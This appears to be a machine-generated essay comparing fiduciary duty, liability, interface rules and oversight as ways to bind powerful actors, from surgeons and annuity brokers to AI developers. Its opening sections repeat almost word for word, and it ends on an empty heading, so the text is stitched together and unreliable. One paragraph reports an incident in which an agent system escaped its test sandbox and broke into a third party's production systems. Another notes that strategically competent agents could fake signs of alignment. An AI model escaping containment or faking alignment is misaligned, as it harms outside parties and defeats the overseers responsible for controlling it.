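# Fiduciary duty, liability and interface rules: how institutions bind powerful actors, and whether the same tools work for AI

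## Asymmetric power and the tools used to limit it

One party has asymmetric power over another when it makes decisions that affect the other's important interests and the other cannot check it, match it or easily leave. Doctors have this power over patients, fund managers over savers, airlines over passengers, and firms over people who live downwind of their factories. Legislatures and courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have long tried to limit such power, mostly without trying to change what the powerful think. They forbid trustees to profit from the trust, make careless drivers pay for the harm they cause, require consent before an operation and send inspectors into chemical plants. Lawyers and computer scientists have recently proposed the same tools for companies that build and sell artificial intelligence.

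### The patient and the surgeon

A surgeon who recommends removing a patient's gallbladder to treat gallstones has discretion over whether to operate, which technique to use, and what to do if the tissue looks worse than it did on the scan. There is an information gap because the surgeon can read the scan and the patient cannot. The gap remains after the operation, since recovery doesn't prove that surgery was needed and the patient can rarely tell whether a complication came from bad luck or bad work. The patient also depends on the surgeon, because the patient's own body is at stake and only someone with the training can operate. Finally, exit is difficult, because a second opinion takes time and money and the patient cannot leave halfway through the operation.

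If one of these parts is missing, the relation is different. For example, a shopkeeper has full discretion over prices, but the customer can read the label and leave.

Courts divide the relation somewhat differently. Justice Wilson of the Supreme Court of Canada, dissenting in the 1987 case *Frame v. Smith*, looked for three features in relationships that call for special duties, which the legal research company Alexi lists: one side has scope for discretion or power, that side can use it unilaterally to affect the other's legal or practical interests, and the other is peculiarly vulnerable to it. In *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability*, Miller (2011) considers whether "power" in such a list should mean access to someone's interests, influence over them, or authority over them. Miller argues for authority because people confer or accept it on purpose, while access and influence can arise by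 chance. The surgeon's power fits this definition because it begins with the patient's consent, without which the cut would be a wrong.

The surgeon and the factory both have asymmetric power as defined above, but only the surgeon has the kind Miller has in mind. The factory affects its neighbours' lungs without having any authority over them. A legal tool that applies only where someone has entrusted authority to another will therefore leave out people who never did so.

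### Why a contract is not enough

A contract is the usual remedy between equals, but it works poorly between a patient and a surgeon. It could require the surgeon to operate through small incisions unless the gallbladder is badly inflamed, and in that case to open the abdomen unless the patient's heart is too weak for the longer recovery. Nobody knows all such conditions in advance. The patient would need the surgeon's knowledge to know which clauses to ask for, and a patient with that knowledge would have little need for the surgeon's advice. Even a perfect contract would be difficult to enforce, because the patient would be asleep when the surgeon made the choice.

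Paying for results does not make the contract work either. Recovery depends on the illness as well as on skill, so a surgeon paid only for cures would go unpaid when good treatment failed, and would have a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

Economists call this kind of agreement an incomplete contract. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied the idea to fiduciary duty. When it costs too much to specify and monitor the expert's conduct, the parties leave the terms open. The law fills the gap with broad duties of loyalty and care, which stand in for the terms the parties would have reached if they could have bargained over everything. A court later applies those duties to what the expert actually did. The expert keeps the discretion the client is paying for and charges a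 premium to make up for the profitable opportunities that the duties rule out.

Other scholars, including Miller, derive the duties from the structure of the relationship rather than from the cost of bargaining. The two accounts lead to much the same result for the gallstone patient. They may lead to different results where the stronger side drafts the contract, since a company that sees the duties as default terms has an obvious motive to exclude them. The weaker side's signature can mean very little in online services. Benthall and Shekman note that most users do not read the contracts they accept on a screen, and that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that draws uninformed consent, even if no designer intended it.

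### Four tools

**Fiduciary duty** is a legal duty to use entrusted discretion for the benefit of another person, the beneficiary, with loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out acting under a conflict of interest or taking unauthorised profit, and care requires reasonable skill and caution. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines medicine without the duty: an unethical physician could steer a patient into expensive treatment that does no good, and the patient could not be expected to know. The duty is owed only to particular people, so a surgeon owes it to the patient but not to a passer-by.

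**Liability** makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. *The Alignment Mistake*, an essay on Tom Slee's website, illustrates the difference with a driver, who can crash without having done anything wrong, and a maker of explosives, who is responsible for the outcome regardless. The duty of care in negligence is separate from a fiduciary's and is owed to more people. *Modularity and Morality in the Law of Torts* (Smith, 2011) observes that duties in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongful harm, often hold toward people in general. A surgeon driving home, for example, owes care to every cyclist on the road. Payment comes after the harm, but expecting to pay gives people a reason to be careful beforehand.

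An **interface rule**, as used here, governs the point where a powerful actor's decision reaches other people. It sets what the actor must disclose, get agreement to, keep under a cap, log, or leave others able to stop. The term is not settled in law. The actor's intentions make no difference, so a surgeon who operates without explaining the risks and obtaining consent breaks the rule even if the motive was kindness. A limit on what a factory may release from its chimney is also an interface rule in this sense. EU law uses "interface" more narrowly, to mean roughly what appears on the screen. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, bars online platforms from designing their "online interfaces" so as to deceive or manipulate users.

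**Oversight** is licensing, certification, inspection, audit and accident investigation by a body other than the actor. A medical board decides who may operate, and outside reviewers can examine a surgeon's results. Oversight is the tool best suited to the information gap. The gallstone patient sees one operation, but a reviewer with several hundred records can notice that one surgeon's patients bleed more often than they should, even if none has complained. This works only if the reviewer has the power to obtain the records and the expertise to read them.

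| Tool | Whom it binds | Toward whom | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | The person or firm that holds entrusted discretion | Specific beneficiaries | During the relationship; courts enforce it afterwards |
| Liability | Whoever causes the harm (under negligence, only if careless) | Often people in general, strangers included | After the act; the prospect of paying affects choices before it |
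| Interface rules | The actor whose decision reaches others | Whoever the decision reaches | Before the act (disclosure, consent) and during it (caps, stops); logs help afterwards |
| Oversight | The actor who needs the licence or faces the inspection | The public, through the overseeing body | Before (licensing), during (inspection, audit) and after (investigation) |

Whether a tool acts before or after harm matters most when the harm cannot be undone. Damages come too late for a patient who dies in surgery, so a country that used liability alone would depend on the threat of damages to make surgeons careful beforehand.

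None of the four requires anyone to establish what kind of person the surgeon is. The duty of loyalty comes closest to a rule about motive, but a surgeon who takes a secret commission from a device maker breaches it even with good intentions.

### The parties in AI deployment

An AI system involves more parties than an operation does. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and can change it. The deployer is the company or person that puts the model to use, often for customers, such as a bank that builds a savings assistant on a developer's model. The user is the customer who asks the assistant where to put their money. A third party is anyone the system affects who did not choose to use it. Finally, there is the model, which increasingly works as an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

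Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from a triad of user, AI and developer, because the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of an assistant. Lange also describes a model by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that includes society as a fourth party. Where developer and deployer are different companies, Lange assigns duties according to what each controls. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors and revises the system owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. In the bank's case, the developer may have decided how readily the model flatters people, while the bank decides whether it recommends the bank's own funds.

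All the elements of asymmetric power are present when someone has relied on an assistant for months. The developer can change the assistant's behaviour, memory and persona. Users cannot see the training data or test results, so they cannot verify that the system is working in their interest. Leaving also becomes harder as they disclose more and build up a history with the assistant. I would not push the comparison with surgery too far, because the user can close the window, and someone who asks for one recipe depends very little on the developer. Lange limits the argument to extended use for roughly this reason. Long-term users currently have less protection than patients do. According to Erickson, conversational AI has no fiduciary duty to its users today, and a system could favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

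## Asymmetric power and the tools used to limit it

Power is asymmetric when one party makes decisions that affect another's important interests and the other cannot check that power, match it or easily leave the relationship. Doctors hold this kind of power over patients, fund managers over savers, airlines over passengers, and factory operators over people who live downwind. Legislatures and courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have long tried to limit such power, mostly without trying to change what the powerful think. They forbid trustees to profit from the trust, make careless drivers pay for the harm they cause, require consent before an operation and send inspectors into chemical plants. Lawyers and computer scientists have recently proposed applying the same tools to companies that build and sell artificial intelligence.

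### The patient and the surgeon

Suppose a surgeon recommends removing the gallbladder of a patient with gallstones. The surgeon has discretion over whether to operate, which technique to use, and what to do if the tissue looks worse than the scan suggested. The surgeon can also read the scan, while the patient cannot, and this information gap remains after the operation. The patient may not know whether they would have recovered without surgery, and can rarely tell whether a complication came from bad luck or bad work. The patient also depends on the surgeon, because their own body is at stake and only someone with the training can operate. Exit is difficult too, because a second opinion takes time and money, and the patient cannot leave halfway through the operation.

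If any of these parts is missing, the relationship is of a different kind. For example, a shopkeeper has full discretion over prices, but the customer can read the label and leave.

Courts break down the relationship somewhat differently. The legal research company Alexi lists three general features of relationships that call for special duties, which Justice Wilson of the Supreme Court of Canada named in her dissent in *Frame v. Smith* (1987): one side has scope for discretion or power, that side can use it unilaterally to affect the other's legal or practical interests, and the other is peculiarly vulnerable to it. In *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability*, Miller (2011) considers whether "power" in this setting should mean access to someone's interests, influence over them, or authority over them. Miller argues for authority, because people confer or accept it on purpose, while access and influence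 can arise by chance. The surgeon's power fits this account because it begins with the patient's consent, without which the cut would be a wrong.

A factory affects its neighbours' lungs but has no authority over them. The surgeon and the factory both have asymmetric power, but Miller has only the surgeon's kind in mind. A legal tool that depends on entrusted authority will leave out people affected by power they never entrusted to anyone.

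### Why a contract is not enough

Equals would ordinarily solve this problem with a contract. The patient and the surgeon could try to write one that requires small incisions, unless the gallbladder is badly inflamed, in which case the surgeon would open the abdomen, unless the patient's heart is too weak for the longer recovery. But there would be many more conditions, and nobody knows all of them in advance. The patient would need the surgeon's knowledge to know which clauses to ask for, and with that knowledge would hardly need the advice. Even a perfect contract would be hard to enforce, because the patient would be asleep when the surgeon made the choice.

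Paying for results does not fix the contract either. Recovery depends on the illness as well as the surgeon's skill, so a surgeon paid only for cures would sometimes go unpaid for good work and would have a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

Economists call an agreement that leaves some terms open an incomplete contract. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied this idea to fiduciary duty. When it would cost too much to specify and monitor an expert's conduct, the client and the expert leave the terms open. The law fills the gap with broad duties of loyalty and care, which stand in for the terms the two would have agreed on if they could have negotiated every detail. A court later applies those duties to what the expert actually did. The expert keeps the discretion the client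 is paying for, and charges a premium to make up for the profitable opportunities that the duties rule out.

Other scholars, Miller among them, derive the duties from the structure of the relationship and not from the cost of bargaining. The two accounts lead to much the same result for the gallstone patient. They may lead to different results where the stronger side drafts the contract, since a company that sees the duties as default terms has an obvious motive to exclude them. The weaker side's signature can mean little in online services. Benthall and Shekman note that most users do not read the contracts they sign digitally, and that a system whose training rewards clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that draws uninformed consent, even if no designer intended it.

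### Four tools

Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use entrusted discretion with loyalty and care for the benefit of another person, called the beneficiary. Loyalty means that the fiduciary must not act under a conflict of interest or take unauthorised profit, and care means using reasonable skill and caution. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines medicine without this duty, where an unethical physician could steer a patient into expensive treatment that does no good and the patient would have no way of knowing. A fiduciary owes the duty only to particular people, so a surgeon owes it to the patient but not to a passer-by.

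Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, which gives people who expect to pay a reason to be careful beforehand. Under negligence, the actor pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. *The Alignment Mistake*, an essay on Tom Slee's website, illustrates the difference with a driver, who can crash without having done anything wrong, and a maker of explosives, who is responsible for the outcome regardless. The duty of care in negligence is separate from the fiduciary's and extends to more people. *Modularity and Morality in the Law of Torts* (Smith, 2011) points out that duties in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongful harm, often hold toward people in general. A surgeon driving home, for example, owes care to every cyclist on the road.

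"Interface rule" is not a settled legal term. Here it means a rule about the point where a powerful actor's decision reaches other people, such as what the actor must disclose, get consent for, limit, log, or let others stop. The rule applies whatever the actor's intentions, so a surgeon who operates without explaining the risks and obtaining consent has broken it even if she acted out of kindness. EU law uses "interface" more narrowly. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, bars online platforms from designing their "online interfaces" in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and there an interface is roughly what appears on the screen. In the wider sense used here, a limit on what a factory may release from its chimney is also an interface rule.

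Oversight is licensing, certification, inspection, audit and accident investigation by a body other than the actor. A medical board decides who may operate, and outside reviewers can examine a surgeon's results. Oversight does more than any of the other tools to narrow the information gap. The gallstone patient sees one operation, but a reviewer with several hundred records can notice that one surgeon's patients bleed more often than they should, even if none has complained. Oversight works only if the reviewer has the expertise to read the records and the power to obtain them.

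| Tool | Whom it binds | Toward whom | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | The person or firm that holds entrusted discretion | Specific beneficiaries | During the relationship; courts enforce it afterwards |
| Liability | Whoever causes the harm (under negligence, only if careless) | Often people in general, strangers included | After the act; the prospect of paying affects choices before it |
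| Interface rules | The actor whose decision reaches others | Whoever the decision reaches | Before the act (disclosure, consent) and during it (caps, stops); logs help afterwards |
| Oversight | The actor who needs the licence or faces the inspection | The public, through the overseeing body | Before (licensing), during (inspection, audit) and after (investigation) |

Whether a rule takes effect before or after harm matters most when the harm can't be undone. Damages after a fatal operation come too late for the patient, so a country that relied on liability alone would depend on surgeons being careful because they might have to pay damages.

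None of these tools requires anyone to establish the surgeon's character. The duty of loyalty comes closest to a rule about motive, but surgeons who take a secret commission from a device maker breach it even if their intentions are good.

### The parties in AI deployment

An AI system involves more parties than an operation does. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and can change it. The deployer is the company or person that puts the model to use, often for customers, such as a bank that builds a savings assistant on a developer's model. The user, in that case, is the customer who asks the assistant where to put their money. A third party is anyone the system affects who did not choose to use it. The model is also involved, increasingly as an AI agent, which takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

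Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from a triad of user, AI and developer, reasoning that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of an assistant. Lange also reports a model by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that includes society as a fourth party. Where developer and deployer are different companies, Lange assigns duties according to who has control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors and revises the system owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. In the bank's case, the developer may have decided how readily the model flatters people, while the bank decides whether the model recommends the bank's own funds.

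All the parts of asymmetric power are recognisable when someone has relied on an assistant for months. The developer can change the assistant's behaviour, memory and persona. Users cannot see the training data or evaluation procedures, so they cannot verify that the system is working in their interest. Leaving also becomes harder over time because of what they have disclosed to the assistant and the history they have built up with it. The comparison with surgery is still loose, because a user can close the window, and a person who asks for one recipe depends very little on the developer. Lange confines the argument to extended use, where reliance has had time to develop. But even long-term users lack the protection patients have. According to Erickson, conversational AI has no fiduciary duty to its users today, and a system could favour an advertiser over the user without the user's knowledge.

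Third parties can be in a worse position than users. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its test environment during an internal test of its hacking ability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, though people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals of such requests and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Because Hugging Face had not entrusted OpenAI with anything and had no relationship with it to end, fiduciary duty, on Miller's definition, would not have covered the case, but liability, interface rules and oversight could.

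The model itself is a party only in a loose sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. This instruction is an incomplete contract because it doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it must come back for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. An employer who gave a person this task would rely on pay, supervision and the threat of sanctions, but Kolt argues that such remedies might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. DeBardeleben makes the related point that a model has no career or professional standing to protect. So for now the law has to act on the companies around the model, and Erickson would also place a fiduciary duty on them.

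### Training the model or binding its maker

The main alternative is disposition training, which shapes how a model tends to behave by training it on written principles and feedback. The aim is for the model to decline to help with a fraud, for example, even when no filter or supervisor would stop it. One form is Constitutional AI, which *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) critically describes as an attempt to give models internal constraints through self-critique and AI feedback. DeBardeleben compares such efforts to moral formation in people and adds that societies do not rely on moral formation alone.

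Some critics want to rely very little on an AI's internal alignment. Pierucci and colleagues, in *Institutional AI* (2026), argue that once agents become strategically competent, safety cannot depend on what happens inside them, because signs of good internal alignment are then easy to fake and impossible to verify. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes fiduciary obligations for AI deployers and independent oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence. Both proposals resemble how the law treats surgeons, whose inner character courts cannot inspect either.

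The resemblance is imperfect because a surgeon who fears a lawsuit also performs the operation, while a company that fears one is not present when its agent chooses each of several thousand actions. DeBardeleben, who favours institutional controls, concedes that liability affects the model only through the organisation, and warns that it comes mainly after the damage unless the organisation has already turned it into preventive controls. A well-trained disposition is at least present when the model acts. The question is therefore how far the law can reduce reliance on the model's character by binding developers and deployers. The answer depends partly on how well these tools have worked on doctors, fund managers, airlines and polluters, and partly on how far companies can control their own models, since a duty to prevent harm is of limited use when the company does not know how to comply.

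## Fiduciary duty in finance and medicine

Judges first developed fiduciary duty for people who managed property on someone else's behalf, and later applied it to company directors, business partners, lawyers and investment advisers. Benthall and Shekman trace the idea to Hammurabi's Code, but the strict rules that English and American courts use today come mostly from English trust cases. Economists have measured the duty's effects most closely in finance. Courts still disagree about whether doctors owe it.

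### How the duty arises

Trustees, company directors and lawyers owe a fiduciary duty as soon as they take up the role, whatever they and the other party intended. In other relationships, courts look at what the parties did. Benthall and Shekman list relevant facts, such as whether one person cultivated the other's trust, claimed to be an expert, and gave advice that the other relied on. English judges emphasise what the person undertook to do. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998), Lord Justice Millett described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that give rise to trust and confidence.

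Much of the litigation in finance is about whether an adviser is a fiduciary at all, because the rest of the doctrine applies only to fiduciaries. Stockbrokers argue that they are salespeople, that their advice comes free with the sale, and that the customer approves every trade. American courts have often accepted this argument when the customer controls the account, but have imposed the fuller fiduciary duty when the broker does. The answer also varies by state.

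### Conflicts, profits and consent

The duty of loyalty consists of two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, fiduciaries may not act where their own interest, or a duty to someone else, could conflict with the beneficiary's interest. Under the no-profit rule, they may not keep a gain obtained through their position, even if the beneficiary lost nothing.

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) concerned a lease of the profits of Romford market, which a trustee held for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child because he could not hold a child to its terms, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to hold it for the child and account for the profits, even though nobody had proved fraud and the child could not have had the lease anyway. Lord King admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who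 might not have the lease". But a court has no good way of finding out how hard a trustee tried to renew a lease for a beneficiary, and Lord King expected that very few would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could keep the ones that landlords refused to renew.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) shows more clearly how harsh such a strict rule can be. A family trust held shares in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one of the beneficiaries used information they had gained while acting for the trust to buy control of the company, and turned it around. The trust made about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, made them give up their profit, although everyone accepted that they had been honest and that the trust was better off. The court allowed them generous pay for their work.

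A fiduciary may act despite a conflict of interest, and keep the profit, if the beneficiary gives informed consent. The beneficiary must first learn every fact that matters to the decision. An investment adviser's client must know the size of the commission, who pays it, and whether a cheaper product would do the same job. A line in the small print that the firm "may receive commissions" is not enough. A patient who consents to an operation agrees to the treatment and its risks, which is different from consenting to a doctor's conflict of interest.

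Some statutes prohibit certain conflicts of interest even if the beneficiary consents. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the 1974 federal law on private workplace pensions, for example, generally forbids fiduciary advisers to take pay that varies with their advice. Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* explains that advisers can take such pay only under a Labor Department exemption and must meet its conditions.

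### Care and remedies

The duty of care concerns how a fiduciary reaches a decision. In trust law it takes the form of the prudent investor rule. Benthall and Shekman describe an older American rule, from *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), that directed trustees to prefer regular income to speculation. Under the modern version, which follows portfolio theory, each investment is assessed by its effect on the risk and return of the whole fund, so a trustee may hold a risky share if the rest of the fund balances it. A trustee who investigated properly and still lost money has not breached the duty.

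The Labor Department proposed in 2026 to make this emphasis on process more explicit. As National Law Review's *Back to the Future* describes it, the proposal would create a presumption that those who choose the funds for a workplace pension acted prudently if they could document a well-reasoned evaluation of at least performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, comparable investments and complexity. Critics say savers could still rebut the presumption in court, so it may not prevent many lawsuits.

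Fiduciaries with several beneficiaries also owe a duty of impartiality. A trustee may have to choose investments for a widow who needs income now and for children who will inherit the capital. According to Benthall and Shekman, the trustee does not have to treat them equally but must not let self-interest or favouritism influence the balance between them.

The remedies for carelessness and disloyalty differ. To recover for carelessness, a beneficiary must normally prove a loss and show that the fiduciary caused it. For disloyalty, the court can grant a remedy without proof of loss. It can order the fiduciary to pay over the profit, treat property as belonging to the beneficiary (as Lord King did with the lease), undo the transaction, or cancel the fiduciary's fee. This matters because beneficiaries can rarely show what loyal advice would have earned them. Since *Mothew*, English courts have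 distinguished the two duties more sharply than American courts, and do not count care as a fiduciary duty even when a fiduciary owes it.

### From trustees to investment advisers

In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), New York's highest court held business partners to a trustee's standard. Walter Salmon had leased a Manhattan hotel for twenty years and ran the building, and Morton Meinhard had put up half the money to convert it in return for a share of the profits. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner offered Salmon a much larger lease that also covered the neighbouring plots, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court gave Meinhard almost half of the new venture. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that partners in such a venture owed each other "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Judge Andrews, writing for the three dissenters on the seven-judge court, argued that the two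 men had agreed on a venture with a fixed end and that Salmon owed nothing beyond it.

The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 required professional advisers to register and forbade them to defraud clients. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court interpreted the ban on fraud as imposing a fiduciary standard. Capital Gains sold a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold its own holding at a profit after the price rose. The lower courts had refused to act because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, had not shown that the firm intended to injure clients or that they had suffered any actual loss. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to show either. Clients who knew about the firm's trades could have judged whether its advice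 was disinterested.

The SEC had asked the court to make the firm disclose its trades, a much milder remedy than the one imposed on the trustee in *Keech*. Disclosure has remained central to the duty of investment advisers. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Act, an adviser can proceed despite many conflicts of interest if it discloses them fully and fairly and the client gives informed consent. The Act excludes brokers whose advice is only incidental to their trading business and who charge nothing extra for it. For decades these brokers were held to a weaker standard, suitability.

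### A $100,000 recommendation

Suppose a saver brings $100,000 to an adviser who can recommend either of two annuities, which are insurance contracts that turn savings into later income. Both have the same guarantees and earn 5% a year before costs, but one pays the adviser a 7% commission ($7,000) and the other pays 2% ($2,000). Insurers usually pay the commission themselves and recover it through higher charges or lower returns. For simplicity, assume it all comes out of the saver's balance on the first day. After ten years, $93,000 grows to about $151,500 and $98,000 to about $159,600, so the 7% product leaves the saver with roughly $8,100 less.

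Under a suitability standard, a broker needs reasonable grounds to believe that a product fits the customer's age, finances and aims. If an annuity fits this saver, both products meet the standard. The broker can sell the expensive one and keep the $7,000, and the saver has no claim, because the standard does not require the broker to sell the cheapest suitable product.

Under a duty of loyalty, the extra $5,000 in commission creates a conflict of interest. The adviser has to recommend the cheaper annuity, or disclose both commissions and the cheaper alternative and get the saver's consent, which an informed saver seems unlikely to give. An adviser who sells the 7% product without that consent faces a claim for the $8,100 loss or the $7,000 commission, though generally not for both in full. If the expensive product's investments did so well that the saver came out ahead, the saver could still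 claim the commission but not a loss.

Taking away the profit deters the adviser only if somebody discovers the breach. If a court takes the whole $7,000 with probability p, the expensive sale earns the adviser $7,000 × (1 − p) on average, while the cheap sale earns a certain $2,000. The cheap sale is therefore more profitable only when p is above about 71%. Legal costs, a lost licence or a damaged reputation would lower that threshold. But most savers never learn that a cheaper product existed, so the chance of discovery is probably far below 71%.

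Brokers in the United States now face something between the two standards. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities, and to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. That would probably rule out the 7% sale if the two products were equivalent. But firms can still pay brokers by commission, so brokers are still tempted to recommend the products that pay them more.

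### Whether fiduciary duty is a kind of contract

Easterbrook and Fischel argue in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that fiduciary duties fill the gaps in an incomplete contract and have no special moral basis. Their view explains well why the duties differ so much between fields. In Benthall and Shekman's catalogue, trustees must keep trust property separate from their own, directors must not take business opportunities that belong to the company, and lawyers must guard their clients' confidences. Clients in each field would plausibly have asked for such terms.

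DeMott, in *Beyond Metaphor* (1988), answers that the parties' bargain, real or hypothetical, does not explain what courts do. She describes fiduciary obligation as a device for controlling one person's discretion in relationships whose character calls for it. Tamar Frankel derives the duty from entrustment. As Benthall and Shekman explain her reasoning, clients hand over money and patients their bodies, which exposes them to harm that ordinary commercial good faith does not guard against. Miller, who grounds the duty in authority over another person's affairs, explains the no-profit rule more directly. The fiduciary holds that authority for the beneficiary, so any profit from it should go to the beneficiary too.

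The remedies are hard to explain under the contract view. A court that finds a breach of contract normally compensates the loss and lets the party in breach keep any extra profit, but the men in *Boardman* had to give up their profit even though the trust had gained. A contractarian can reply that parties who know how hard disloyalty is to detect would agree beforehand to a remedy that removes the temptation. Lord King reasoned similarly. The reply is less convincing for the child in *Keech*, who never agreed to anything, although whoever set up the trust arguably bargained on the child's behalf.

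The two sides also disagree about waiver, and legislatures and courts have not settled on one theory. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company remove fiduciary duties entirely by agreement, leaving only a basic contractual duty of good faith. In England, *Armitage v Nurse* (1998) upheld a clause that excused a trustee even from gross negligence, but the court would not have allowed one that excused dishonesty. The US Investment Advisers Act voids any clause that waives compliance with it. The contract view is most persuasive when both parties to an agreement have lawyers, while a ban on waivers matters most to a saver who signs a standard form.

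### Evidence from annuity sales

Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty in every state, but brokers owe one only in states where the courts impose it under common law. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference as something close to an experiment. It examines records of individual deferred annuity sales, in which the saver pays now and draws the income later. It compares sales on either side of state borders, where customers and local economies should be similar. Investment advisers serve as a check, because a border that changes only the brokers' duty should not affect advisers in the same way.

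An earlier draft by Bhattacharya and colleagues reports that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point without reducing the volume of sales. If that is a yearly gain, $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 3% a year would be worth about $3,300 more after ten years. The sales finding is some evidence, at least in this market, against the main objection to extending the duty, which is that legal risk will drive advisers away from ordinary savers.

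Returns could have improved for two reasons. The duty might add fixed costs, such as paperwork and compliance staff, and change the average quality of advice only by changing which firms stay in the market. Or it might make each piece of bad advice more expensive to give, because a bad recommendation can lead to a lawsuit. If only the fixed costs mattered, a stricter duty could keep closing firms without making any remaining adviser more careful. Bhattacharya and colleagues find both effects, and in their simulations advice keeps improving as the duty becomes stricter. That prediction depends on their model of the market, since no state has tried the stricter versions. Better advice also would not help savers who could no longer find an adviser.

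In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed a rule that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

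InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports figures from a draft of the same study. Total sales of variable annuities fell 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, while sales of high-expense ones fell 52%. Anything else that made annuities less attractive that year could explain part of the drop, but it would not easily explain why sales of expensive products fell so much more than the rest. The Department proposed the rule in April 2015 and did not finish it until April 2016, so firms seem to have changed what they sold because they expected the duty.

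### The Labor Department rule in 2026

The first Trump administration began to undermine that rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. This left in place a 1975 regulation that defines when giving investment advice makes someone a fiduciary under ERISA. According to Mondaq, an adviser must meet all five parts of the regulation's test to be a fiduciary. The adviser must make recommendations about securities or other property, do so regularly, and have a mutual understanding with the client that the advice will serve as a primary basis for the client's decisions and will fit the client's particular needs.

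The word "regularly" matters most when people change jobs or retire. They often move their savings from a 401(k), their employer's plan, into an individual retirement account. This rollover may be the largest financial decision of their lives, and many take advice on it only once. National Law Review notes that one-time rollover advice will typically not make the adviser a fiduciary under the 1975 test. If the $100,000 in the example came from a 401(k) and the saver met the adviser once, ERISA's ban on varying pay would probably not apply.

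The Department tried to close this gap with a new rule in April 2024, its third attempt since 2010, according to Mondaq's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule And 2020 Interpretation Of Five-Part Test* (2026). Industry groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect. The Department, by then under the second Trump administration, stopped defending the rule in November 2025 (Antonakakis, *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, 2026). One court vacated it on 12 March 2026 on an unopposed motion (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, *Order and Final Judgment*, 2026), and the other court did the same five days later.

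The US Department of Labor removed the rule from the federal code on 18 March and restored the five-part test. The change took effect on 20 April, according to IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026), a notice from a benefit plan association. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reports that the Department does not plan to write a replacement. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026), a law firm update from July, describes the same position.

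Antonakakis, a lawyer who advises investment firms, tells them that they must still meet the conditions of a 2020 exemption when they recommend rollovers. They have to analyse whether the rollover is in the client's best interest, explain their reasons, fees and conflicts in writing, acknowledge that they are fiduciaries, and review their compliance every year. But a firm needs the exemption only if it is a fiduciary, so a saver who meets an adviser only once may get none of these protections.

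Regulation Best Interest and the states' best-interest standards also stay in force, as InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) points out. The state standards matter for annuities that are not securities, because the SEC's regulation does not cover them. Most states follow a model from their insurance commissioners' association that requires agents to act in the buyer's best interest, but the model's definition of a material conflict of interest leaves out commissions.

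### Why the physician's status is disputed

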